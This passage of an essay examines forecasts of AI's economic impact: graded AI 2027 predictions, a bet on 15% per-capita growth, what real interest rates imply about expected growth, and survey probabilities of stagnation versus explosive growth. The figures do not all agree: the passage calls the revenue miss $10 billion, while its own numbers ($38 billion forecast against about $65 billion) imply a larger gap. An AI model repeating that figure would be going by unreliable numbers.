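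Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

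The misses in the table aren't independent. Many of them may have the same cause, which is that AI progress sped up after 2024 and many forecasters expected it to return to its earlier pace. That mistake is still serious, and it weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' low estimates of what AI will be able to do.

Forecasters' record on AI's capabilities, sales and use doesn't show that their GDP forecasts are too low, and the long-run GDP forecasts can't be checked yet. Even the revenue miss, at $10 billion, is only about 0.03% of US GDP. The only GDP forecast that Todd could check was that AI would not have a large effect by now, which he and most other forecasters got right.

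The economists' forecasts may fail first on adoption, which connects AI's capabilities to GDP. The economists expected AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. If Todd's figure of 5.7% at the end of 2025 measures the same thing, and the share keeps rising at that pace, it will pass 10% around the end of 2027.

*Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that about 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a singularity. That would take growth of about 8% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is far from explosive.

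In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker said it would not be surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. Even a correct forecast about mathematics, however, is only weak evidence about GDP. Epoch AI's staff also said publicly that economic growth could reach 10% a year.

### The bet on 15% growth

Moll's bet that US output per person won't rise 15% within one year by the end of 2033 is a more direct test. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the rise is measured from the previous peak, so recovering from a recession doesn't count toward the 15%. For example, if output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose 17%, it would fall short because it would reach only about 105, or 5% above the peak.

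EconoTimes, relying on a description by the economist Arnold Kling, reports that Moll staked $80,000 against $20,000. The bet's own page gives larger stakes, but the odds are 4 to 1 in both versions. MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are on the side of fast growth. Hanson is on Moll's side, even though his 1998 model allowed for an economy that doubles every two weeks.

Unless someone has other reasons to bet, backing fast growth at these odds makes sense only if they think it has more than a 20% chance of happening by 2033. In 2022, the median AI expert gave a 25% chance to a similar outcome for the world economy, but by 2100. The backers are therefore much more optimistic than most AI experts were four years ago.

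The bet doesn't measure what most informed people believe. Its odds only show that a few people put the probability on opposite sides of 20%, whereas a market price changes as new traders join. Money would also be worth less to anyone who won by betting on explosive growth, because they would probably be richer by then. They might therefore want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify.

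We should know well before 2033 which side is likely to be right. If growth in output per person started at 2% in 2026 and rose by a third every year, it would be close to 5% in 2029 and reach 15% in 2033. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reports a forecast for 2027 that roughly fits that path, but growth of 3.3% would also fit an ordinary boom. The economist Gad Levanon expects 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes.

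### What interest rates can reveal

Far more money depends on long-term interest rates than on any bet between economists. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today, so lenders should demand higher interest. The standard equation is

real interest rate = ρ + γ × growth of consumption per person

where ρ is people's impatience and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3% after inflation. Zero growth implies 1%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

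In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from low real interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was around 4% in early 2000, during the internet boom, fell below zero at times in 2021, and was about 2.5% in late 2025. The 2025 yield is good evidence that investors are far from certain of explosive growth.

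It is much weaker evidence that they consider one unlikely. Consider a bond that pays everything after 30 years, at a time when investors think there is a 10% chance of explosive growth well before then. In that case the payment would be worth almost nothing to them, because they would already be rich. Investors should therefore pay about 10% less for the bond. Spread over 30 years, this raises the yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year:

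| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |

Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by a third of a percentage point, so we can't infer from interest rates whether investors put the chance of an explosion at 2% or at 10%. Rates also depend on who gets richer. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down, while companies that borrow to build data centres push them up.

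Stagnation is just as hard to detect. If ρ were 1%, the negative yields of 2021 would imply shrinking consumption, but few people expected consumption to keep shrinking for 30 years.

### Stagnation and explosion on the same scale

Forecasters in these surveys and bets were not asked for explicit probabilities of both stagnation and explosive growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes forecasts ranging from stagnation to explosive growth, but that range doesn't show how likely either outcome is.

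The closest thing to a common scale is in the study by Karger and his co-authors. They fitted a bell curve to each person's low, middle and high forecasts and averaged the curves within each group. This gives the following probabilities for average GDP growth in 2045–49:

| Group | Below 0%, all things considered | Above 10%, all things considered | Below 0%, after rapid AI progress | Above 10%, after rapid AI progress |
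|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7.2% | 0.9% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 5.8% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 5.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 7.4% |

Overall, economists consider a shrinking economy eight times as likely as growth above 10%. If AI progress is rapid, they consider the two about equally likely, while AI experts consider growth above 10% five times as likely as a shrinking economy.

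Neither category exactly matches stagnation or explosive growth. Growth slightly above zero could also be stagnation, and five years of falling GDP might result from a war or a depression that later ends. Growth above 10% would be extraordinary for a rich country but could be only a third of the explosive threshold.

The numbers for extreme growth also depend heavily on the bell curve. Suppose a forecaster expects 3.5% growth and gives a 10% chance to growth above 7%. The fitted curve then puts the chance of 30% growth at less than one in a billion billion, although the forecaster never gave that estimate. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing a weak economy with a strong one than for estimating the chance of explosive growth.
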